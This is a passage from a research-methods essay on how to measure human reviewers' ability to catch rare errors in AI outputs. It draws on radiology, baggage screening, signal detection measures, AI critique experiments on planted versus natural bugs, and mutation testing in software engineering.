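*Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) examined much rarer errors. It tested whether three AI models could tell from X-rays if tubes in patients' chests were in the right place. The breathing tube was misplaced in ten (0.8%) of the 1,276 X-rays that showed one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified breathing-tube positions with 99.2% accuracy but detected none of the misplaced tubes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite detected six of the ten but wrongly reported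 78% of the well-placed tubes as misplaced.

To compare the models with two radiologists, Güzel and colleagues put together 377 images. They included all ten misplaced breathing tubes, all 38 misplaced feeding tubes and 80 of the 347 misplaced central lines (tubes into large veins), and added images of devices in normal positions. This raised the share of misplaced breathing tubes, but there were still only ten. Claude missed all of them, yet with so few cases its true catch rate could still be as high as 28%. They had drawn their initial 5,000 images from a public collection of about 40,000 that experts had already labelled. The whole collection probably contains about 80 misplaced breathing tubes, so starting with a larger pool would have helped more than sampling more selectively.

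Enrichment changes some measures but not others. The table shows this for a reviewer with a catch rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, assuming that both rates stay the same when errors become more common. In practice, they may change.

| Measure | Half the outputs wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 45% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| d′ | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% |
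| Overall accuracy | 70% | 94.5% |
| Share of rejections that are right | 90% | 8% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 37% | 0.6% |
| Matthews correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The first four measures are safe to use only if the study's errors and correct outputs each resemble ordinary ones. Choosing flagged bugs breaks this condition, so the catch rate in the worked example needed weights.

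Güzel and colleagues' results show how much the choice of correct cases can matter. In their main collection, 98% of images showed a central line, and the models correctly recognised its absence in only 9% to 28% of the images without one. In a Spanish collection where 49% of images had a central line, they did so in 64% to 70%. A likely reason is that 103 of the 106 images without a central line in the main collection showed some other tube, which is easy to mistake for one, while the Spanish sample was designed to include images with no tubes at all. Güzel and colleagues instead attribute the change to how common the lines were, which is less likely because the models received each image separately, with no information about the rest of the collection.

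### Choosing items as the study goes on

In the worked example, researchers decide in advance which outputs the experts will check. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced a framework for choosing outputs as the labels come in. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts how likely each output is to be wrong. Researchers draw an output at random, favouring likely errors, and an expert labels it. The researchers can then update the surrogate and draw again.

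Because the draws favour errors, a simple average would exaggerate the error rate. The usual correction gives the m-th of M labelled items, drawn from a pool of N, the weight

v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the chance that the item had of being drawn at that step. If every remaining item had the same chance, v is 1. An item that was unlikely to be drawn gets a larger weight, as the unflagged bugs did. The formula also allows for the pool shrinking as experts label more of it.

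Updating the surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute with large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave the surrogate a few labelled examples at the start and never updated it. Their method still typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times its size.

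*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds an inexpensive surrogate model that guesses the label of every item in the pool. The experts' labels then mainly correct those guesses, which reduces the uncertainty when the guesses are good. For right-or-wrong scoring, the standard selection rule described in the paper favours items in proportion to the square root of their predicted chance of error, the same rule that improved the code example. The method also mixes in some random draws, so every item has some chance of selection, however confident the surrogate is.

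If a model can produce new outputs on demand, researchers can generate more failures instead of searching for old ones. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but use more computation on half-written responses that seem to be heading for failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a version of the model altered to fail more often. In one example, 124 of 1,024 responses were failures. Weighting can correct for how often each failure appears, but it can't add failures that the altered model almost never produces.

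All these methods estimate how often a model is wrong. To measure catch rates with them, researchers would also have to show the errors to reviewers. Reviewers with and without explanations should see the same selection, because otherwise a difference in catch rates could come from the choice of errors.

Wrong labels can badly distort an adaptive study because it oversamples items where the model's answer differs from the label. In one of Berrada and colleagues' tests, active testing did poorly until they removed the items with the largest differences. Of the 45 most extreme items, 75% had the wrong label. In the code example, if one of the two unflagged bugs turned out to be correct code, the estimated number of bugs would fall from 98 to 79 and the catch rate would rise from 31% to 38%. A second expert should therefore check the errors with the largest weights first.

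## Setting how often errors appear

Enriched sampling makes errors common enough to study, but it may change how people look for them. Weighting the results back to ordinary use assumes that reviewers would catch the same bug equally often whether half the code is wrong or 1% of it. This assumption is doubtful because people searching X-rays and other images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

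People miss more targets when targets are rare. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which Kunar (2022) describes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures had one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

People also seem more likely to miss a target when its particular type is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still,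 if 1% of a company's code has a bug, any one type of bug may appear in only one piece in a thousand, and reviewers may be especially likely to miss it.

### The same cancers at work and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect on professionals doing their normal job. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the work of 14 hospital radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in about three hours, knowing they were in a study. The last two rows of the table follow from the published error rates.

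| | At work (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in practice, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those. The laboratory half alone would have given a catch rate of 88% for cancers that radiologists caught 70% of in practice.

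Rarity may not explain the whole gap. In the laboratory, flagging a healthy mammogram harmed no patient, and that alone could have made the readers more willing to flag mammograms. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists at work should have been more motivated because the patients appeared to be real, and so should have missed fewer cancers. The difference in d′ could be due to chance, since the radiologists at work judged each cancer only once.

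Laboratory experiments can change the prevalence while keeping everything else the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons, from 29 publications, of a low prevalence (1% to 30%) with one near 50%. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 times the typical spread between people, but their d′ did not reliably change. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices.

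The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. There are also exceptions, such as *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy.

### Why people miss rare targets

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the effect, and these lead to different predictions about when an explanation will help.

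One is the stricter criterion, which means that reviewers notice the odd line of code but want more evidence before rejecting it because bugs are rare. An explanation that improves discrimination will still help these reviewers, although their catch rate may rise by less. The next table shows how the useful explanation from the code example, which raised d′ from 1.03 to 1.52, affects reviewers with three different criteria.

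| False-alarm rate | Catch rate without the explanation | Catch rate with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 75% | 18 points |
| 5% | 27% | 45% | 18 points |
| 1% | 10% | 21% | 11 points |

If the top row describes people in a study with many errors and the bottom row describes them in their real job, the study will overstate the gain by more than half.

People may also stop searching too soon. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Rich and colleagues in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare and more often never looked at the target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss to incomplete search. If reviewers skim when bugs are rare, a critique that points to the faulty line could help more then than when bugs are common, as long as they read it. A critique that points to the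 wrong line could also do more harm, because reviewers who skim may never reach the right one.

The third account is habit. After pressing "no target" hundreds of times, people press it again before they have thought. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer and found that they caught many of their own misses. Kunar lists several later experiments in which the effect persisted even when people could make such corrections, so habit is probably only part of the cause. Where habit does cause misses, anything that makes reviewers pause would help, including a worthless explanation. Giving both groups a confirmation step would stop the effect of pausing from being mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

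A study can collect evidence on all three causes of missed errors. Reviewers who marked the faulty line as odd but still accepted the code had too strict a criterion for reporting an error. Those who never opened the part with the bug stopped searching too early, and those who undid their answer seconds later had pressed the button out of habit.

### Machine help with rare cancers

Kunar's experiments combine rare cancers with computer assistance. Students with no medical training judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, and 100 of these had a cancer that Kunar had added to a healthy image. A simulated detection system drew red boxes around suspicious spots. It boxed the cancer in 60 of the 100 cases, boxed the wrong place in 20 and drew nothing in the other 20. It also drew a box on a quarter of the healthy images.

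People missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared with the image, and 21% when they had to give a first answer before seeing the boxes, with no significant increase in false alarms. Most of the benefit came from cases where the box was in the wrong place. Where the box was right, people did slightly worse if they saw it late, missing 11% instead of 6%. The better order therefore depends on how often the tool is right, and showing the boxes from the start might work better with a more accurate tool. In code review, the equivalent of showing the boxes late would be to have reviewers record a verdict before reading the critique.

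In a separate experiment, people could choose whether to see the boxes. They asked for them on only 34% of images and missed 32% of cancers. A company that puts critiques behind a button might have the same problem, so a study of that design should record how often people press the button.

None of Kunar's conditions left out the boxes entirely, so these experiments compare ways of presenting help but don't measure its benefit over having no help. They also used only one prevalence, 10%. Kunar cites experiments by Drew and colleagues that compared prevalences. People searched for a letter T among Ls, and misplaced marks did more harm when the T was rare. If the same is true of critiques, a study in which half the code is wrong will underestimate the harm misleading critiques do when errors are rare.

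Kunar also points out that developers usually test detection software on sets of mammograms with many cancers, and that the software has brought little benefit in clinics. Cancers are rarer in clinics, which is a plausible reason for the small benefit, though clinics differ from tests in many other ways.

### When d′ misleads

Since prevalence moves the criterion, researchers need a measure of discrimination that stays the same when only the criterion moves. On X-rays of luggage, d′ also changes. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 airport security officers work normally for half of a test and, for the other half, pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten officers who hardly changed how many bags they rejected. Under the stricter rule,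 the other 21 caught more of the prohibited items they knew from training (90% instead of 79%) and raised more false alarms (25% instead of 9%).

Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, but they probably did not become worse at the job. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item, and they spent longer on each bag.

The likely cause is the assumption that suspicion varies equally for both kinds of bag. Some prohibited items are obvious and others are nearly invisible, so suspicion varies more among bags that hold one. A measure called dₐ allows for this:

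dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of suspicion for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. With s set to 0.6, the officers' dₐ was 2.03 when they worked normally and 2.08 when they were stricter with bags, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s from the confidence ratings of 122 officers and got an average of 0.54. They recommend reporting dₐ with s = 0.5 alongside d′ when a study has no confidence ratings.

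Bugs vary in difficulty too, so code review could have the same problem. Suppose s is 0.6 and reviewers catch 57% of bugs with a 20% false-alarm rate when half the code is wrong. When bugs become rare, the reviewers become more reluctant to flag code, and their false-alarm rate falls to 2%. With no change in ability, they would catch about 29% of bugs, and their d′ would rise from 1.03 to 1.51. This increase, caused only by bugs becoming rarer, is almost exactly the same as the one the useful explanation produced in the code example.

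This also makes it harder to interpret the finding by Caruso and colleagues that d′ hardly changes with prevalence. When s is well below 1, a stricter criterion should raise d′. If d′ stays level, people may have become worse at telling targets from non-targets.

Researchers should not borrow an s of 0.5 or 0.6 for code review, because those values come from luggage screening. Sterchi and colleagues warn that these values make little sense when people are poor at the task, since the formula then implies that some criteria would lead to worse results than guessing. Researchers can estimate s from their own data by asking reviewers how likely each piece of code is to be wrong. They still need a suitable s when comparing two groups at the same prevalence, because the explanation may change the criterion.

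### Attempts to reduce the misses

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose.

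Scattering the extra targets through the work seems to be just as effective. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 probe trials, each with a target and feedback, into 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which had a target. The probes helped people find more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms were rare with or without them.

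The benefit was narrow, though. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes showed each letter. People improved more at detecting a letter the more often it appeared in the probes, and did not improve at detecting a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more common probe but did not inspect more shapes overall, which may explain the narrow benefit. If a company plants only missing permission checks in its reviewers' daily work, the reviewers may get better at noticing only that kind of error.

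A T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it, which helps explain why Becker and colleagues saw so few false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, used a harder target, a blurred disc that represented a tumour in a noisy image. They compared two arrangements that took the same amount of work. In double screening, two people viewed every image and a third settled their disagreements. In the other, one person viewed each image, and the time saved was used for catch trials, extra images that always had a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

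People probably found more targets with catch trials, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth trying in clinics. The experiment was small, with 13 or 14 people doing the first viewing in each arrangement. Bugs are probably more like blurred discs than letters, because correct code can look wrong even on a close reading.

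Changing the feedback that people receive can have a similar effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images for prizes. The users decided whether white blood cells were blasts, which are cancerous, and received feedback on a third of the images. Blasts made up 20% of the images without feedback for everyone, but the share among images with feedback was 20% for some users and 50% for others. On the images without feedback, users in the 50% group missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though those images were no different. By the same logic, a practice session in which half the code is buggy could make reviewers more suspicious throughout the main study.

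Pooling people's answers may not remove the effect. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students missed 51% of blasts when only 10% of cells were blasts. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because a vote amplifies whatever most people do. In the code example, three independent reviewers who each catch 27% of bugs would catch only 18% by majority vote. Rejecting code whenever at least one of them objects would catch 61%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 14%.

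Asking for probabilities worked better. Some DiagnosUs users estimated the chance that each cell was a blast, and Epping and colleagues corrected the estimates with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. They chose α and β to fit the images whose answers they knew, first for each person and then for averages of nine people. In the group whose feedback matched the true 20%, the corrected averages missed about 9% of blasts with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Majority votes on plain yes-or-no answers missed 28%. The users evidently had much of the information they needed and were underestimating the chance of a blast. A company could correct its reviewers' estimates in this way if it had enough code with known answers.

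### From pictures to code

All of these experiments used images, and people often decided within seconds. In Kunar's second experiment, their first answers took about 1.3 seconds on average. A code review can take 50 minutes, which is too long for accepting the code to be a reflex, so the habit account probably matters little for long reviews. It could matter for short ones that people approve with a click.

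Stopping early is roughly like skimming, but a programmer can read every line and still miss a bug because it involves two distant parts of the program. Eye movements don't explain that kind of miss. The narrow benefit of probes may not transfer well either, because two missing permission checks can look entirely different on the page, unlike two Ts.

The criterion seems the part most likely to carry over. In Epping and colleagues' study, users judged a single cell, with nothing to search for, and still missed more blasts when blasts seemed rare. A sensible reviewer should also want stronger evidence of a bug when bugs are rare, whatever the material.

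Some judgements could shift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories with blurred boundaries and got no feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to count more borderline items as belonging to it. Someone who checks a model's answers for a rude tone might likewise start to judge polite text as rude as real rudeness becomes rarer. The effect is less likely when a test can settle the question, such as whether code works.

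### Which prevalence to use

Testing two error rates is better than testing one, because a study in which half the outputs are wrong cannot show what happens when errors are rare. A 1% rate usually requires too many outputs, so the practical choice for the lower rate is around 5%, which needs a fifth as many outputs for the same number of errors.

It is uncertain how well 5% stands in for 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted roughly in proportion to the gap between the two prevalences, so going from 50% to 5% would produce about nine-tenths of the shift from 50% to 1%. But misses in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment almost doubled between 10% and 1%, and none of the pooled comparisons went below 1%. Results at 5% can therefore test whether rarity matters, but they should not be extrapolated to predict the catch rate at one in a thousand.

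The mix of bugs matters as much as the number of bugs. If all the bugs in the 5% condition are of one type, reviewers will learn to look for it. Spreading the bugs over many types keeps each type as rare as it would be in real work.

### What to tell reviewers, and whether to give feedback

Telling people how common errors are can be enough to shift their criterion. In the experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students knew the share of blasts before each block and got no feedback after practice, yet they still missed more when blasts were rare. Explaining the purpose of extra targets does not cancel their effect. Chen and Howe's participants knew why the catch trials were there and still became more willing to report targets.

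The instructions should therefore match what reviewers would know at work and be the same with and without explanations. If the company would tell its staff that the model is usually right, the study can say so in the 5% condition. In the condition where half the code is wrong, that statement would be false, and reviewers would soon notice. A neutral alternative is to tell reviewers that some pieces have bugs and that the share may differ from what they are used to. Asking reviewers at the end what share they thought was wrong shows whether perceived prevalence differed between the conditions as intended.

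Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each item makes the criterion shift considerably larger. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Summary feedback after a block of items had no clear effect, but all the evidence on it came from a single publication. Programmers seldom learn right away whether code they approved was sound, so a study of ordinary review should normally give no feedback during the main task. Practice can include feedback if errors are as common in the practice items as in the main ones.

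### How long sessions should be

Performance can also change within a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which radiologists and other trained readers read sets with many abnormal cases. The table shows the change from the start to the end of a session.

| Cases in one session | Change in catch rate | Change in false-alarm rate |
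|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 points | −3 (could be chance) |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | −5 (could be chance) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (could be chance) | −27 |
| 50 mammograms | −7 (could be chance) | −7 (could be chance) |
| 27 mammograms | +15 | −8 |

Readers became less willing to report a problem in the longer sessions. In the shortest sessions they improved, perhaps because they were warming up. They also sped up by 9% to 23% in every study that recorded time. The original researchers had not designed their studies for this question, and most used only a few different case orders, so some of the later cases may have been harder. The CT scans scrolled at a fixed speed, which makes that task unusually tiring.

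The number of cases is a poor guide for code, because reviewing 27 pieces at 50 minutes each would take more than 22 hours. Sessions should be no longer than people normally spend reviewing at a stretch. Researchers can put the bugs in a different random order for each reviewer and include each item's position in the analysis. If reviewers work both with and without explanations, half should start with each condition, because otherwise tiredness will worsen the results of whichever comes second.

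### Crossing two prevalences with two explanation conditions

The most direct test uses four groups of reviewers. Suppose everyone reviews 100 short pieces of code, each taking about three minutes. Five contain test bugs, and only these count towards the catch rate. The other 95 set the prevalence of bugs.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong | 5 test bugs, 95 correct pieces | The same code, with critiques |
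| 50% wrong | 5 test bugs, 45 other bugs, 50 correct pieces | The same code, with critiques |

Different reviewers get different test bugs, drawn from one pool that all four groups share. The false-alarm rate is measured on 50 correct pieces that appear at both prevalences. Any difference then comes from how people review, not which code they saw. The first twenty or so pieces should contain no test bugs, to give reviewers time to form an impression of how common bugs are. Each reviewer should work at only one prevalence, because a period with many targets can affect how people search afterwards.

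The result of interest is the gain from critiques at 50% minus the gain at 5%. Because four catch rates contribute to it, the number of judgements of test bugs needed in each group, for 80% power, is

n = 7.85 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / (difference between the gains)²

Suppose critiques raise the catch rate from 57% to 75% when half the code is wrong but leave it at 27% when 5% is wrong. Detecting that difference in the critiques' effect takes about 200 judgements in each of the four groups. With five test bugs per reviewer, and the earlier allowance for one person's judgements resembling each other, each group needs 56 reviewers, for a total of 224 people working five hours each.

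Detecting a smaller difference takes many more judgements. If the gain shrank only from 18 points to 11, as in the table of criteria, each group would need about 1,300. A study of affordable size can therefore show that critiques stop working when bugs are rare, but it will probably miss a drop this small. The drop would also appear only in the catch rates, because d′ improved equally in every row of that table. Researchers should decide before they start whether "the explanation helps less" means a smaller gain in catch rate or in d′. A company that wants fewer bugs in its code should choose the catch rate.

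## Testing whether gains on planted errors carry over to natural ones

The 18-point gain in the running example comes from flaws that people planted, but a software company wants to know how much critiques help with the bugs its model writes by itself. The two gains could differ even with the same reviewers, pay and error prevalence, because people choose which kinds of errors to plant, and critiques may explain some kinds better than others.

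OpenAI researchers tested critiques on both planted and natural errors in 2022 and again in 2024. They did not design either experiment to compare the gains on the two kinds of error, and the results show how hard that comparison is.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. A third of the summaries came from a language model, a third from people writing them as well as they could, and a third from the same people trying to mislead the reader with a flaw that was hard to spot. In half of the reviews, the reviewer also saw up to eight critiques written by the same language model.

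The people who planted the flaws also described them, and later checked whether reviewers had found them and whether each criticism was valid. Reviewers found 27% of the planted flaws without critiques and 45% with them. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 73% without critiques and 71% with them. But reviewers made more criticisms when they had critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary based on the published averages. All of these summaries had a planted flaw, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate.

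Critiques raised the share of the model's own summaries that reviewers criticised from 54% to 78%, and the average quality rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The 24-point rise is larger than the 18-point rise on planted flaws, but nobody had a list of the true flaws in these summaries. Some of the extra criticisms may be false alarms, because the model had to produce critiques of every summary, including perfect ones. In a separate check, people found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best model's summaries. If that share applied here, reviewers with critiques must have criticised at least 8% of the summaries without good reason. The share may be lower here, because this experiment used longer texts, which are probably harder to summarise well.

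The two figures also measure different things. Reviewers got credit for a planted flaw only if they found that particular flaw, while any criticism of the model's summaries counted. Most of the additional criticisms were minor, and many were about something the summary had left out.

### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues had contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written for ordinary requests. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran a critic, a version of GPT-4, and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the researchers.

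The natural bugs came from code that a contractor had earlier rated low because of a clear fault. On average, they were less severe than the planted bugs, and people found them easier to catch. This is to be expected, because bugs that someone has already caught tend to be easier to catch. Suppose half of a model's bugs are easy, with a 60% chance of being noticed, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A reviewer would catch 35% of them on average. But six in seven of the bugs caught would be easy, so a second reviewer shown only those caught bugs would catch 53% of them.

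Contractors selected the planted bugs in the opposite way, favouring ones that the critic sometimes missed. If critiques had helped more with one set than the other, readers could not have told whether planting or selection caused the difference.

On the natural bugs, contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews in 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The assisted reviews also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The comparison is good evidence that critiques helped people describe natural bugs, but it doesn't provide a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, because the contractors wrote reviews rather than accepting or rejecting code.

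McAleese and colleagues trained the critic mostly on code with planted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. A company that trained and tested a critic on the same kind of planted bugs would not notice which types of error the critic had stopped mentioning.

A smaller experiment in the same project came closer to measuring a catch rate on natural errors. McAleese and colleagues collected model-written solutions to difficult competition problems and ran tests to find which ones worked. Contractors saw a working solution and a failing one, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had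 sampled many solutions to get a working one but only one critique of each solution. They had also picked problems that people found hard, and the critic was an early version. The result is a reason not to assume that critiques help people catch natural errors, though it doesn't show that they fail to help in general.

Both critics are now far behind current models. McAleese and colleagues suggested having models plant the bugs, so that they would look more like a model's own mistakes, and other researchers have since done this. In a later study of natural errors alone, Recchia and colleagues found that research guidance GPT-4 wrote to help people check its own answers did not improve people's accuracy.

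### Answers that someone had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on many ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When the critic flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first contractor had rated flawless.

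The critic selected the answers in the first group, and these were presumably worse than average, so the fourfold difference doesn't show that critiques made contractors four times as likely to notice a serious problem. The next table gives an invented example in which critiques have no effect on contractors.

| Answers rated flawless | Number | Serious problems a contractor would find unaided | Share |
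|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reports a problem | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| Critic reports nothing | 800 | 12 | 1.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The real effect of the critiques could be anything from zero to most of the gap. To measure it, the researchers could have taken only answers in which the critic reported a problem and shown the critique to a random half of the contractors. They would also have needed experts to check the answers independently, because a critique can convince a contractor that a sound answer is poor.

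The audit is better evidence that a critic can choose which answers experts should check than that its critiques change anyone's mind. A contractor who reviewed the answers the critic picked out found serious problems in about one in four.

### Detectors trained on planted errors

More recent comparisons of planted and natural errors come from studies of automatic detectors and of training. These studies had no human reviewers, so they cannot show how much an explanation helps people, but they do show how a set of planted errors can mislead.

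In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find false statements in scientists' peer reviews of each other's papers. A model planted the errors for training, for instance by changing a number or inventing a comparison. Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews alongside the papers and found that 20 (1.7%) made a false claim about the paper. The table compares the model Qwen3-32B before and after training. The false-alarm rates for planted errors were calculated from the published precision and catch rates.

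| | Catch rate: before → after training | False-alarm rate: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with planted errors | 61% → 85% | 36% → 13% |
| Real reviews | 95% → 100% | 30% → 22% |

The trained model caught all 20 natural errors, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that training on planted errors carries over. The fall in false alarms supports this, but the catch rate is very weak evidence. The untrained model had already caught 19 of the 20, so training could add only one. Even with a perfect score on 20 errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 86%. The experts may also have left the subtlest false claims out of the answer key, in which case the catch rate doesn't reflect whether the model found them.

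The false alarms matter more in practice. The trained model flagged 272 reviews to find the 20 with errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, caught 17 and wrongly flagged about three. The trained model's false-alarm rate had been 13% on the reviews with planted errors, so anyone relying on that figure would have underestimated how many sound reviews it would flag.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on planted bugs were over 90% accurate on other planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings were right on real software. The paper attributes this drop to differences between planted and real bugs, and adding a second round of training on real bugs gave much better results. But rarity alone could cause a similar drop, because a smaller share of warnings is right when bugs are rare. A fair test of transfer should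 therefore compare catch rates and false-alarm rates instead.

Gains on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones even when the two match very closely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models to correct themselves while multiplying four-digit numbers or solving small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted errors into correct worked solutions, each followed by a remark that it was a mistake and then the right step. They had studied the errors that such models make and imitated them. In multiplication, at least 95% of each model's own errors exactly matched one of 10,000 planted errors.

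The models learned to recognise planted errors but often missed natural ones. In multiplication, Google's Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it often repeated the original mistake.

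Wu and colleagues think the reason is that natural errors depend on context. A model's own calculation leads it to make errors at particular steps, while the planted errors fell at random steps. This problem is probably worse for a model checking its own work than for a person checking a model's, since a person doesn't share the weakness that caused the error.

However, a critic might miss the same bugs as the model that wrote the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human code review with AI agents, acknowledges that a model may fail to flag the kind of security flaw it tends to write. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, the critic and the version of ChatGPT they compared it with started from the same partly trained model. If the critic does miss the same bugs, its critiques will help reviewers less with natural bugs than with bugs a person planted. Testing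 a critic from a different model family on the same natural bugs would show how much this matters.

### Artificial faults in software testing

Software engineers have argued about a similar question for decades. To evaluate a set of automatic tests, they make many copies of a program, each with one small artificial fault, and count how many of these "mutants" the tests detect. A typical change replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deletes a line. Tests that detect many mutants should also detect many real faults, but only if the artificial faults resemble real ones.

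In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five large Java programs. For each fault, they took the developers' existing tests and added the one that exposed the fault. They counted the fault as coupled to the mutants if the added test also detected a mutant that the others had missed. They found this coupling for 73% of the faults.

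The artificial faults did not cover the other 95. Stronger versions of the usual changes would have covered 25 of them, such as passing two values to a function in the wrong order. Another seven needed new kinds of change. For the remaining 63, the researchers could think of no simple change to produce anything similar. More recently, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faults in a program's overall method. If the same is true of the bugs a company plants, its study could overestimate the benefit of critiques.

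Just and colleagues also found that sets of tests that detected more mutants tended to detect more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger sets detect more of both. When they compared sets of the same size on 420 real faults, the correlation was weak. They also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real faults. Still, the sets that detected the most mutants found significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size.

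Later work has not settled the matter. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compares 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults on a stricter scale of similarity. About half of the real faults had at least one closely matching mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants closely matched any real fault. A company that plants bugs should therefore choose ones that resemble its real bugs, since planting many won't make up for a poor resemblance.

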